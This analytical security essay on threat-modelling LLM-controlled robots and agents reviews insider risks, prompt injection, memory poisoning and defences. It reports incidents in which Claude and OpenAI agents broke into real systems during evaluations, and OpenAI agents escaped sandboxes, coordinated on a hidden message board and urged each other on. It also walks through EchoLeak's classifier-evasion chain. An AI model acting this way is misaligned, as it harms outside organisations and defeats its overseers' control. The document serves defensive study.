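Both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which the companies ran without the full safeguards they use for released models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which meant breaking into a fictional target and retrieving a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that this was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which provided the test environment.

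In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after an OpenAI disclosure prompted the review. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed anything.

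The failed assumption was that the test environment was sealed. Other decisions depended on it, since Anthropic considers it safe to test models without their usual safeguards only if the environment contains the models. No insider had misused their access, and nobody had planted content or tampered with the network. Dehghantanha's list comes closest to covering this case, because its entry for insiders and developers includes errors by people who configure the system.

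Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the model. It found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its account of the failure is convincing for the runs in which the model took its target to be simulated, but less so for the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, yet the attack continued. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but its detailed account reports this assumption in only two of the four runs. A newer research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, though Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

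In the other incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. No human had directed them to do this. They were looking for ways to pass a difficult test. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

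Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI examining what a group of AI agents had done. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, there were about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had assumed that the agents were isolated from the internet and from one another, but they coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. A team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that earlier activity was.

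OpenAI had also assumed that internal tests could run without all the safeguards it applies to released models. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

The agents also influenced one another. One paused after noting in its written reasoning that Hugging Face's systems were outside its task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others declined to take part. Tallam and Chu both list other agents as actors, but there is no reason to include them in a threat model that assumes agents are isolated.

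The Hugging Face incident also shows why error and overreach need different treatment. A model that misreads a number isn't looking for gaps in the gate, so a gap far from normal use may never cause harm. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, kept looking for gaps. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A model that keeps trying an impossible task will search for gaps much as an attacker would. Podala Narasimha's assumption that an attacker controls the agent is therefore sensible for overreach, even when there is no attacker.

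It is harder to say how often a deployed system would behave this way. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. Anthropic's six runs are about one in every 23,500 runs it reviewed, but that isn't a failure rate for ordinary use either, because the models had instructions to attack something.

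### Is the model an insider?

Martin and Mercer argue that personnel security, which manages risk from trusted staff, should extend to AI systems. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest replacing "person" with "entity". The same six variables would then describe human and AI insiders: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing, access and competence.

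The comparison works well for access. The robot's edge server accepts plans from the cloud model because they arrive over a trusted connection, so a login check won't catch a dangerous plan. Martin and Mercer point out that organisations choose AI partly because it can process large volumes of data, which requires wide access. Access also tends to grow. Employees often keep their old permissions when they change roles, and an AI system might persuade an administrator that it needs new ones to finish a task.

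The comparison is much weaker on motive, as Martin and Mercer partly acknowledge. In one of their examples, a model traded on an insider tip and hid the reason from its manager, although its prompt suggested that management disapproved of insider trading. Most employees would see that they could be fired for ignoring management. Martin and Mercer say this isn't obvious to a language model, and they explain the behaviour without assuming any human-like intent to deceive. If they are right, the threat of dismissal or prosecution is unlikely to deter a model. They also note it's unclear whether an AI system could be held accountable, or who should be accountable in its place.

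They are more hopeful about vetting. Judging whether a person is trustworthy takes a long time, but they think it might be possible to evaluate a language model in a day, because automated tests are fast and can be repeated as often as needed. Repeated testing is an advantage, but OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests that the result may not hold when the surrounding software changes. A good result applies to the model together with its prompt, tools and safeguards, so replacing the prompt may be more like hiring someone new than reassigning a vetted employee.

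Much of the disagreement is about whether an insider needs a motive. Martin and Mercer's definition includes harm done unwittingly, so Claude's actions could qualify even if Anthropic is right that the models had no goal of their own. The label also depends on whose system is under discussion. OpenAI's agents started inside OpenAI's infrastructure, but to Hugging Face they were outside attackers.

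It seems better to give the model its own entry in the threat model. The team can start from the insider's column when listing what the model can read, write and approve, but it shouldn't assume that controls designed for employees will work on the model. A separate entry also keeps attention on the people who decided how much access the model would have.

### Combinations

Podala Narasimha notes that adversary capabilities may combine. Insiders, content authors, network adversaries and the model failing on its own form six possible pairs. A pair deserves separate attention when it can defeat a control that would stop either member alone.

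Suppose a warehouse employee can edit the site notes that go into the robot's prompt but can't approve routes or change the gate's policy. The employee adds a note, worded like an official update, saying that a restricted aisle is now open. The employee has read dozens of these updates and knows how they are worded, which an outsider might have to guess. The model then proposes a route through the aisle, and the log records the proposal. Unless the log also records who edited the notes, a reviewer may attribute the incident to model error. Martin and Mercer consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outside group recruits and directs them, so the note's wording might also come from someone with more experience of manipulating models.

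An insider can also help a network adversary by handing over a signing key. In the robot's table, the network adversary's entry for "sign" would change from "nothing" to everything that key can sign, and the check on movement commands would no longer stop that adversary. To find pairs like this, a team can list the capabilities an attacker must lack for each control to work, then ask who could supply them.

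The actors in a combination need not cooperate or even know about each other. An administrator who raises the robot's speed limit to save time doesn't want to hurt anyone, but the next misread distance could cause a much harder collision. Anthropic's incidents similarly combined an honest mistake about internet access with models that kept working on the task they had been given.

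## Insiders: people who already have access

Anyone who works with the robot could misuse the access their job gives them, and most could have done damage before the robot had a language model. The model changes what each of them can reach and how easily anyone would notice the misuse.

### Six roles around the robot

| Role | What the person could do before | What the generative model adds |
|---|---|---|
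| User with few rights, such as a warehouse picker | Request deliveries through a form with fixed choices | Ask in free text for anything the robot is able to do |
| Operator, who supervises the robot and approves its plans | Drive the robot somewhere dangerous | Get a dangerous plan by describing a goal, without knowing any commands |
| Author of the gate's policy | Raise a speed limit or open a restricted zone, with effects on a few known routines | Make the same edits, with effects on plans that nobody has seen yet |
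| Administrator who holds keys | Sign commands directly, replace software, delete logs | Rewrite the prompt, so that harmful commands arrive by the usual route |
| Developer | Hide a fault or a back door in the code | Hide it in the wording of a prompt template or a tool description |
| Staff of the model provider | Nothing, because the robot didn't depend on the provider | Read the prompts, and change the model or its replies |

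A form that lists twelve destinations is a kind of access control, since a picker can't choose a thirteenth. Replacing the form with free text removes that control unless someone rebuilds it elsewhere. The picker's new power is easy to overlook because the designers may never have thought of the form as a security measure.

The administrator could always have driven the robot into a wall, but a command signed by hand would stand out in the log. If the administrator edits the prompt instead, the orchestrator signs the resulting commands as usual, so they don't stand out.

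*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 publications on attacks and defences, counts employees and partners as insiders if they have special privileges or knowledge. It also includes people who weaken a system by mistake or through lack of expertise. Including them is sensible for developers, because a careless sentence in a prompt template can do as much damage as a malicious one, and the same check might catch either.

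The provider's staff are the hardest insiders to deal with, because the robot's owner can't vet them or see what they do. Jing notes that the behaviour of hosted models may change without notice. If a robot starts planning differently, its owner may therefore struggle to tell tampering from a routine update.

### How the 2025 review scores insiders

Moia and colleagues applied STRIDE to four ways of building or using a language model and scored each threat with CVSS 3.1, a standard ten-point scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. They list "Insider" as a separate threat in two of the four, an application that uses a cloud-hosted model and an agent that assists a user. It scores 6.3 (medium severity) in both. The threat covers a company developer or someone at the cloud provider who changes configuration files or the model itself, or who reads sensitive data.

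In the agent scenario, a malicious email that gets the agent to run code scores 7.1, and inaudible commands aimed at its speech recognition score 7.4. A team working down the list by score would deal with both before turning to insiders.

That order is probably unreliable for insiders, because CVSS gives a lower score to an attack that requires high privileges. When Moia and colleagues changed the privileges required for a different threat from high to none, its score rose. The rule makes sense for outsiders, who have to obtain the privileges first, but insiders already have them.

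The score also doesn't account for who runs the servers. If the model runs in a third party's cloud, its owner doesn't know who has access to the infrastructure. Moia and colleagues consider the insider threat greater there than on a company's own premises, and they acknowledge that neither CVSS nor other scoring methods can show the difference. CVSS also can't account for harm to a person the robot hits, because it measures only harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Moia and colleagues describe their scores as interpretations and references, and the score of 6.3 is best read that way.

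They recommend defending against insiders by encrypting stored training data, strictly controlling access, monitoring the development environment, logging, and requiring strong authentication. Strong authentication is useful here mainly because it helps show who did something. Their full list of defences also includes signature checks and human approval, but they don't list either one against insiders.

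### When the agent has more rights than the person asking

A user with few rights can do harm by getting the agent to use its own. Tallam traces this problem, called the confused deputy, to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The program uses its own rights to act on a target the caller chose, even when the caller has no right to act on that target. For example, a picker who may send the robot to the loading bays but not into the medicine store might get the agent to send it into the store.

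1. The picker types, "Collect the blue crate from the medicine store and bring it to bay 4."
2. The prompt builder adds the request to the prompt. If it includes the picker's name at all, the name is only more text.
3. The model plans a route through the store, since that is how to do what the request asks.
4. The orchestrator turns the plan into commands and signs them with its own key, which is valid everywhere in the warehouse.
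5. The robot's controller finds the signature valid, and the store's door opens for the robot as it does every morning.

Every check passes because it tests only the orchestrator's rights, not the picker's. The attack needs no injected instruction or technical skill, and the picker may not know that the store is off limits.

Podala Narasimha addresses this by attaching the user's identity to the request. The gateway exchanges the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The tool that receives it then allows only what both of them may do:

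effective rights = requester's rights ∩ agent's rights

If the picker may use only the bays and aisles, and the agent may go anywhere, their shared permissions cover only the bays and aisles, so the gate blocks the trip to the medicine store.

Tallam extends the rule to chains in which a person delegates to one agent, which delegates to another:

K* = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here each K is the set of unexpired rights at one step, so no agent in the chain can do more than the most restricted party before it. In Tallam's test on 5,000 random chains, an implementation computed the correct intersection every time and rejected every attempt to pass on a right that the delegating party lacked. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The test simulated the agents and the infrastructure around them, so it shows that the calculation is correct and fast but is not evidence about a complete system.

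The rule works only if the requester's identity reaches the gate by a path the model can't write to. If the model fills in a "requested by" field, the picker can claim to be the shift manager. Scheduled patrols have no requester, so they need a narrow set of rights of their own.

A harder problem is that the intersection depends on who opened the session, but someone else may have written the text in the prompt. If the picker leaves a note that the shift manager's session later reads, any plan based on that note runs with the manager's rights. Tallam includes this among insider threats, since people with elevated authority may misuse it themselves, or someone else may misuse it through them.

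Approval rules can have a similar gap. A rule that requires a supervisor's consent for the command "enter medicine store" would not cover a plan in which a conveyor brings the crate out to the robot. Tallam therefore attaches the approval to the capability, such as removing stock from the store, so that it applies whatever method the agent uses.

### Changing what counts as permitted

An insider who can edit the prompt, the policy or the tool list can misuse the system without anyone exceeding their access rights. For example, the person who writes the gate's policy could allow the robot to drive down an aisle that people use on foot.

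1. The author deletes the aisle from the list of restricted zones and describes the edit as a routine map update.
2. The gate loads the new policy.
3. A week later someone requests an ordinary delivery, and the model proposes the shortest route, which runs down the aisle.
4. The gate compares the route with the policy and allows it.
5. The log records a permitted action that an innocent person requested and the model proposed.

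The record of the delivery doesn't mention the author, who may not even have been at work that day.

Editing the prompt is less dependable. If an administrator deletes the sentence that tells the model to keep clear of people, the model may still propose plans that keep clear of them much of the time, and the gate can refuse any plans that don't. A change to the tool list can get past a gate whose policy is intact. If the policy allows a tool called "move slowly", an insider can change the speed that the tool sends to the motors, and the gate will still allow it because the tool's name is permitted.

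In May 2025 xAI reported that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. Such a change affects what a chatbot's users read, while someone with the same access to the robot's prompt could change where it tries to go.

Tallam suggests a way to detect tampering with the gate, the component that makes decisions. Because the gate is deterministic, an auditor can rerun its past decisions and look for any that don't match the recorded policy. This would expose someone who had altered the gate's code, but not the deleted aisle, because the gate would correctly allow the same route again under the altered policy. To find that edit, the auditor has to compare versions of the policy and check who changed and approved each one.

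### Signatures, expiry dates and a second person

Versioned policies make that comparison possible, as long as the log records which version the gate used for each decision. If the gate also loads only signed versions, someone who can write to its disk but lacks the signing key can't make it load a new one, though an author who holds the key still can.

Podala Narasimha protects tool descriptions in a similar way. When someone approves a tool, the gateway stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of its description, and it blocks the server that supplies the tool if the description later changes. This would catch a supplier who quietly rewrote a description, but not an insider who is allowed to approve the new hash. The hash also doesn't cover the tool's code.

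Permissions that expire limit how long an insider can misuse them. For instance, a technician's access to the robot's settings might end with their shift. Podala Narasimha also ties each human approval to the exact tool and arguments and gives it an expiry time, so nobody can obtain approval for a harmless command and use it for a different one.

These measures don't establish whether the change was a good idea, so two-person approval is needed as well. The second person needs to see the exact difference between the old and new versions. A policy change is fairly easy to judge this way, because a missing aisle shows up as a deleted line, but the effect of a new prompt is much harder to judge from its wording. A team could run the old and new prompts on a fixed set of delivery tasks, several times each because the answers vary, and show the reviewer which plans changed.

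The approval also has to cover the settings that grant access. Podala Narasimha gives a separate platform team control of the agent's cloud permissions, so that an agent able to edit its own configuration can't use it to expand those permissions. This would also limit a developer who maintains the configuration.

### The measured cost of separating duties

Separation of duties means that nobody can both propose and approve a sensitive action. Jing's planner, gate, executor and auditor apply this idea to software. When the gate approves a file, it stores a digest of the file's bytes. The executor recomputes the digest just before running the file, and runs it only if the digests match. Each approval can be used only once.

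Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were necessary. The first version checked the description of an action but not the file, so an attacker could get approval and then swap the file. Two of seven variants of this attack deleted a decoy file, and none worked after the fix. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

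The benchmark has 313 cases. The table shows results for 117 disguised dangerous commands, such as those that spell a protected folder's path in an unusual way, and for 54 ordinary tasks.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

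A simple gate produces the largest drop, and the sandbox, which limits what any process can write to, produces the last 23 percentage points. Dividing the work into four roles accounts for less than half of the improvement.

A separate set of 31 cases covers attacks after approval, such as swapped files and forged or reused approvals. The system blocked 61.3% of these cases without the executor's check of the file's bytes and 90.3% with it. This result is more relevant to human insiders than the headline figure, because someone with access to the disk might try to swap an approved file.

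The drawback was that six of 54 tasks were refused, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Jing originally counted eleven refusals, then removed five after finding that the simulated sandbox had treated reading as writing. The remaining six occurred because the gate allowed folders that the sandbox didn't, so a team could probably reduce refusals by making both allow the same folders. The gate uses no language model, so it incurs no model fees, whereas asking the hosted models to judge the same kind of action cost an average of $0.22 per attempt.

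For comparison, Claude Opus 5 with only an instruction to seek approval failed to carry out 1 of 30 ordinary tasks but let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks. The samples differ, so the exact size of the gap isn't reliable, but a different sample seems unlikely to reverse the result on attacks.

The 7.7% figure is less precise than it looks because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands against the real sandbox, five of the 66 that could test it (7.6%) took effect. None of them were among the five that the simulation had predicted, so the close agreement seems partly due to luck. One of the commands that took effect deleted a file outside the permitted area without warning, because the sandbox didn't restrict deletions on a different drive.

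Testing also revealed four faults that design reviews had missed. One was a programming error that made the system refuse valid requests. A team that judged the gate only by how much it blocked would have mistaken this error for an improvement in safety.

These tests provide useful evidence about containing an agent. But no human insider or approver took part, so they don't show how often a second person would catch a dishonest colleague or how much work would stop while people waited for approval.

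### Collusion, emergencies and small teams

Two-person approval fails if both people want the harm. Having to recruit an accomplice is still an obstacle, since a colleague may refuse and report the request, but software doesn't present the same obstacle. Jing leaves collusion between agents out of scope but cites an industry analysis warning that agents can get round separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. A team that uses a language model as the second reviewer of policy changes shouldn't count it as a second person, especially if the person proposing a change can reword it until the model accepts it.

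Colleagues probably conspire less often than they approve requests without reading them. Tallam warns that reviewers who receive too many requests with little context start to rubber-stamp them. It would help to require a second signature only for changes that widen what the robot may do, and to let one person tighten a limit alone.

Emergency overrides give insiders another way round the rules. In Jing's design, a refusal stands unless someone explicitly overrides it, and a request that nobody answers counts as refused. This default is sensible for an office computer, but it could leave a robot blocking a fire exit. Someone on every shift therefore needs the authority to override refusals, and that person can then do alone what normally takes two people.

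The team can limit the damage by making the override narrow. It might allow the robot only to back away or go to a parking spot, expire after a few minutes, and notify a second person immediately. A review afterwards may deter misuse, but it can't undo a collision. Tallam similarly requires explicit authorisation for irreversible actions. One person should be able to stop the robot alone, and Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that disables an agent. An insider could use this control to halt deliveries out of spite, but for a ground robot that is usually the lesser harm.

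Small companies may not have enough people to separate these duties. If one engineer writes the policy, holds the keys and reviews the changes, giving that engineer three accounts still leaves one person in control of all three duties. The company could ask the robot's manufacturer or installer to countersign policy changes. It could also delay each change by a day and send a plain-language notice to a manager, who may not understand the policy file but can question a change that lets the robot use an aisle previously reserved for people on foot.

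Overlapping roles can cause accidents too. Jing worked alone and ran all the experiments on a single machine. In one run with the sandbox turned off, two test commands reached the live installation through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file. A tripwire detected the change and Jing restored the file.

### Proofs that assume an honest author

Formal guarantees offer the least protection against the person who writes the rules. Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee covers only actions that the gate denies, so it doesn't help when the person writing the policy has decided to allow a harmful one. Tallam's intersection rule likewise starts from rights that somebody assigned. If that person grants the picker access to the medicine store, the intersection will correctly include the store.

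One partial answer is to enforce the most important limits in two places. Podala Narasimha's design checks an agent's request at the gateway and again at the server that controls the cluster, so that a mistake in one policy doesn't lead directly to harm. This protects against a dishonest policy author only if different people control the two policies. Podala Narasimha points out that an organisation can keep its policies in a single repository. This is convenient, but it could also let one insider change both.

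For the robot, the second limit could be a maximum speed, set in the motor controller, that only the manufacturer can change. The policy's author could still send the robot down the wrong aisle, but only at walking pace. The manufacturer's engineer who can raise that limit should also be in the table of insiders.

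## Adversarial content: what the model reads and what it then produces

The phrase "adversarial generated content" can refer to text or pictures that an outsider plants where the robot's model will read them, to the harmful plan or code that the model then generates, or to the cloned voice or forged document that someone uses to get a human to approve the plan. A team that uses the phrase in a threat model should state which it means, because the three need different controls.

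A filter on incoming web pages can't stop a fraudulent phone call to the shift manager or a dangerous plan that the model bases on a page with no deceptive content.

### From a web page to a proposed action

Suppose a picker asks the robot to collect some crates, and the system looks up the supplier's handling instructions online. An attacker has added a sentence to the instructions saying that these crates now go to dock 9, an unwatched dock where an accomplice is waiting.

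1. The system fetches the page and converts it to plain text. The conversion discards colours and font sizes, so a sentence too faint for a human visitor to notice comes out looking like all the others.
2. A retrieval step picks the passages that seem relevant to the request. The attacker's sentence mentions the supplier's crates, so it gets through.
3. The prompt builder places the passage in the same prompt as the picker's request and the safety rules.
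4. The model accepts the sentence as part of its task and proposes a delivery to dock 9.
5. The orchestrator receives a well-formed plan with a destination that the robot is allowed to visit.

If the sentence were on a sign in front of a camera, the vision encoder would convert it, and the rest of the path would be much the same.

Dehghantanha draws such paths as graphs and labels each link with the attacker's technique and the condition it depends on. Here the attacker needs a page the system will fetch, a passage that retrieval will select, a model that will base its proposed action on that passage, and a robot with permission to enter dock 9.

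The planted sentence makes a false claim about where crates go. It need not look like an attack, and the delivery that follows resembles a normal one. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built a public attack contest around harmful actions of this kind. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent emails marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and the user misses the deadline.

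### EchoLeak, an attack on a deployed product

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how planted text can get past several protections in turn. Schneider uses it to argue for tracing whole paths. The research team Aim Labs found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft, and published its account in June 2025.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions. The researchers worded their email as advice to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI assistant, and the classifier did not flag it. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in a less common format. The researchers made the link an image, which the browser loaded without a click. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

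Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers. The attack required the user to ask Copilot a question, which Cross (2026) overlooks in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* when describing the attack as needing no user interaction.

Most of the protections that failed were fixed rules outside the model, and an attacker who finds a gap in a fixed rule can rely on it every time.

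EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, but strangers also plant content for agents to find. The security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Some were servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Of the servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description). This figure covers only the suspicious servers, so it doesn't show how common the problem is overall.

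Ox also found that 82% were already malicious in the first version it saw. Podala Narasimha's hashes of approved tool descriptions detect only later changes, so they would not catch a description that was malicious when it was approved.

### When the agent stores the content

An injection usually ends when the session does, unless the agent saves some of it. After the delivery to dock 9, the model might save a note to memory that this supplier's crates go there. When another picker asks for the same crates a week later, the prompt builder retrieves the note and presents it as the system's own record. The note can still misdirect the robot even if the supplier has since noticed the edit and repaired the page.

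Deng and colleagues demonstrated this kind of memory poisoning on OpenClaw by planting an invented policy rule in the agent's long-term memory. In later sessions, the agent cited the rule when refusing harmless requests. The case study shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would.

Injections can also persist in other stores. Dehghantanha lists search indexes, working files and access tokens among them. A poisoned document in an index can sit unused for months until someone asks a question that matches it. Some planted text also causes the agent to copy it into new notes, so deleting the original doesn't remove every copy.

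An attack on the robot's memory that works only once in 500 attempts can still misdirect every later delivery from the supplier, because the false entry persists. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the source, writer, time and content hash of each memory entry, and the identity of every document included in a prompt. An investigator could then trace the dock 9 note back to the web page and find the deliveries that relied on it. Without those records, the safest option may be to restore the whole memory from a copy made before the attack, which requires knowing when the attack happened.

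### How often injection succeeds

Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In the 41 scenarios, the models used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and hid this in its final reply.

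The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of roughly 19,600. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

These headline rates are too low for a robot because they count only harmful actions that also met other criteria, such as concealment, and a collision does the same damage whether or not the model hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, which is the more relevant rate here, and met the other criteria in about 53% of those attempts.

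In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. That seems slightly too strong, because the rates average over all contestants, including beginners, and a skilled attacker could do better. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

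An earlier contest shows how much the choice of attacks matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the contest covered 22 models and drew almost 2,000 participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts. A little over 3% of these succeeded.

When the organisers replayed a selected set of the successful attacks, a single query made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the test cases. After ten queries, most models broke them in close to 100% of cases.

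Those results are out of date for the strongest models. Anthropic no longer reports the benchmark built from that contest because its recent models score at or near the maximum. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 uses 1,130 attacks from a later round of the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, with 28 new scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

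Anthropic was testing its own product, although the setup didn't obviously favour Claude. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. However, the organisers of the first contest gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. Low scores may partly reflect practice on similar attacks.

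OpenAI's tests suggest that planted content is harder to resist than hostile text typed by the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones. Cross reports a similar gap for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The robot's camera may therefore be harder to defend than the operator's text box.

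### What a 1% success rate means after 100 attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

The formula is useful as a warning, but it predicts measured results poorly. The table compares its predictions with results from the Opus 5 system card and, for Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which covers a different set of attacks.

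| Model | One attempt | Measured after repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The measured figures are all lower, mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%). All the successes came in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had carried the same 0.54% chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios.

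Attempts also resemble one another. An attacker learns little by rewording a trick that the model already resists, but can reuse a text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked at least half the time. After a first success, the average rate of 0.5% or 1% therefore understates that attacker's chance of succeeding again.

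A team would do better to estimate the rate for its own robot and tasks than to put a published average into the formula. It should also consider how many attempts an attacker could make unnoticed. OWASP recommends limiting how often each user can query the model. This slows down experiments by people with accounts, but not by someone who changes a sign in front of the camera every night, because they don't need an account.

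### Training and filtering

Developers train models to resist injection by collecting attacks that work and teaching the model to ignore them, but more attacks don't necessarily produce a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

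The researchers think the larger collection mostly contained rewordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. They then built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against the resulting models less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen for being easy to attack.

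Filters inspect content before the model acts on it, but a filter that discards a suspicious document also discards whatever the user needed from it. Under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time. A robot whose filter rejects every camera frame containing a sign would be safe from planted signs but probably couldn't do its job. Filters that do well on a fixed set of attacks also tend to do worse against attackers who adapt to them, a problem that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) examines.

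In Anthropic's coding tests, its filter helped one model much more than another. It cut the rate of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. Against the more capable Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40.

The results were much better in a browser, where Anthropic combined the filter with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5. With both safeguards, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares this result with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

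It is too early to call the problem "solved". Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of real scenarios. The scenarios also came with attacks already in place, and Anthropic doesn't say whether their creators could revise them after seeing the safeguards at work.

### Limiting what untrusted data can influence

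Google accepts that its filters will miss some attacks. Its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan incoming content, as well as fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses the agent can open or send data to. These rules leave an injection that gets past the classifiers with fewer ways to leak data.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's steps. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

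In the warehouse, the program might fetch the supplier's page, use the second model to extract the dock number, and send the crates there. Planted text on the page can't add a step, such as unlocking the medicine store, because the program is written before the second model reads the page. The text can still change the dock number, but the interpreter tracks that the number came from a web page, and the policy can require that a destination come from the warehouse's own records or have a person's approval.

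CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. In exchange for this lower completion rate, it offers a guarantee that follows from its design, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried. It does depend on the quality of the policies, which someone has to write for each tool. CaMeL also doesn't make the content true, so its summary of a misleading page will be misleading.

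Microsoft's FIDES is a related design that *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* (PYMNTS) describes as using information flow control to block indirect injection deterministically.

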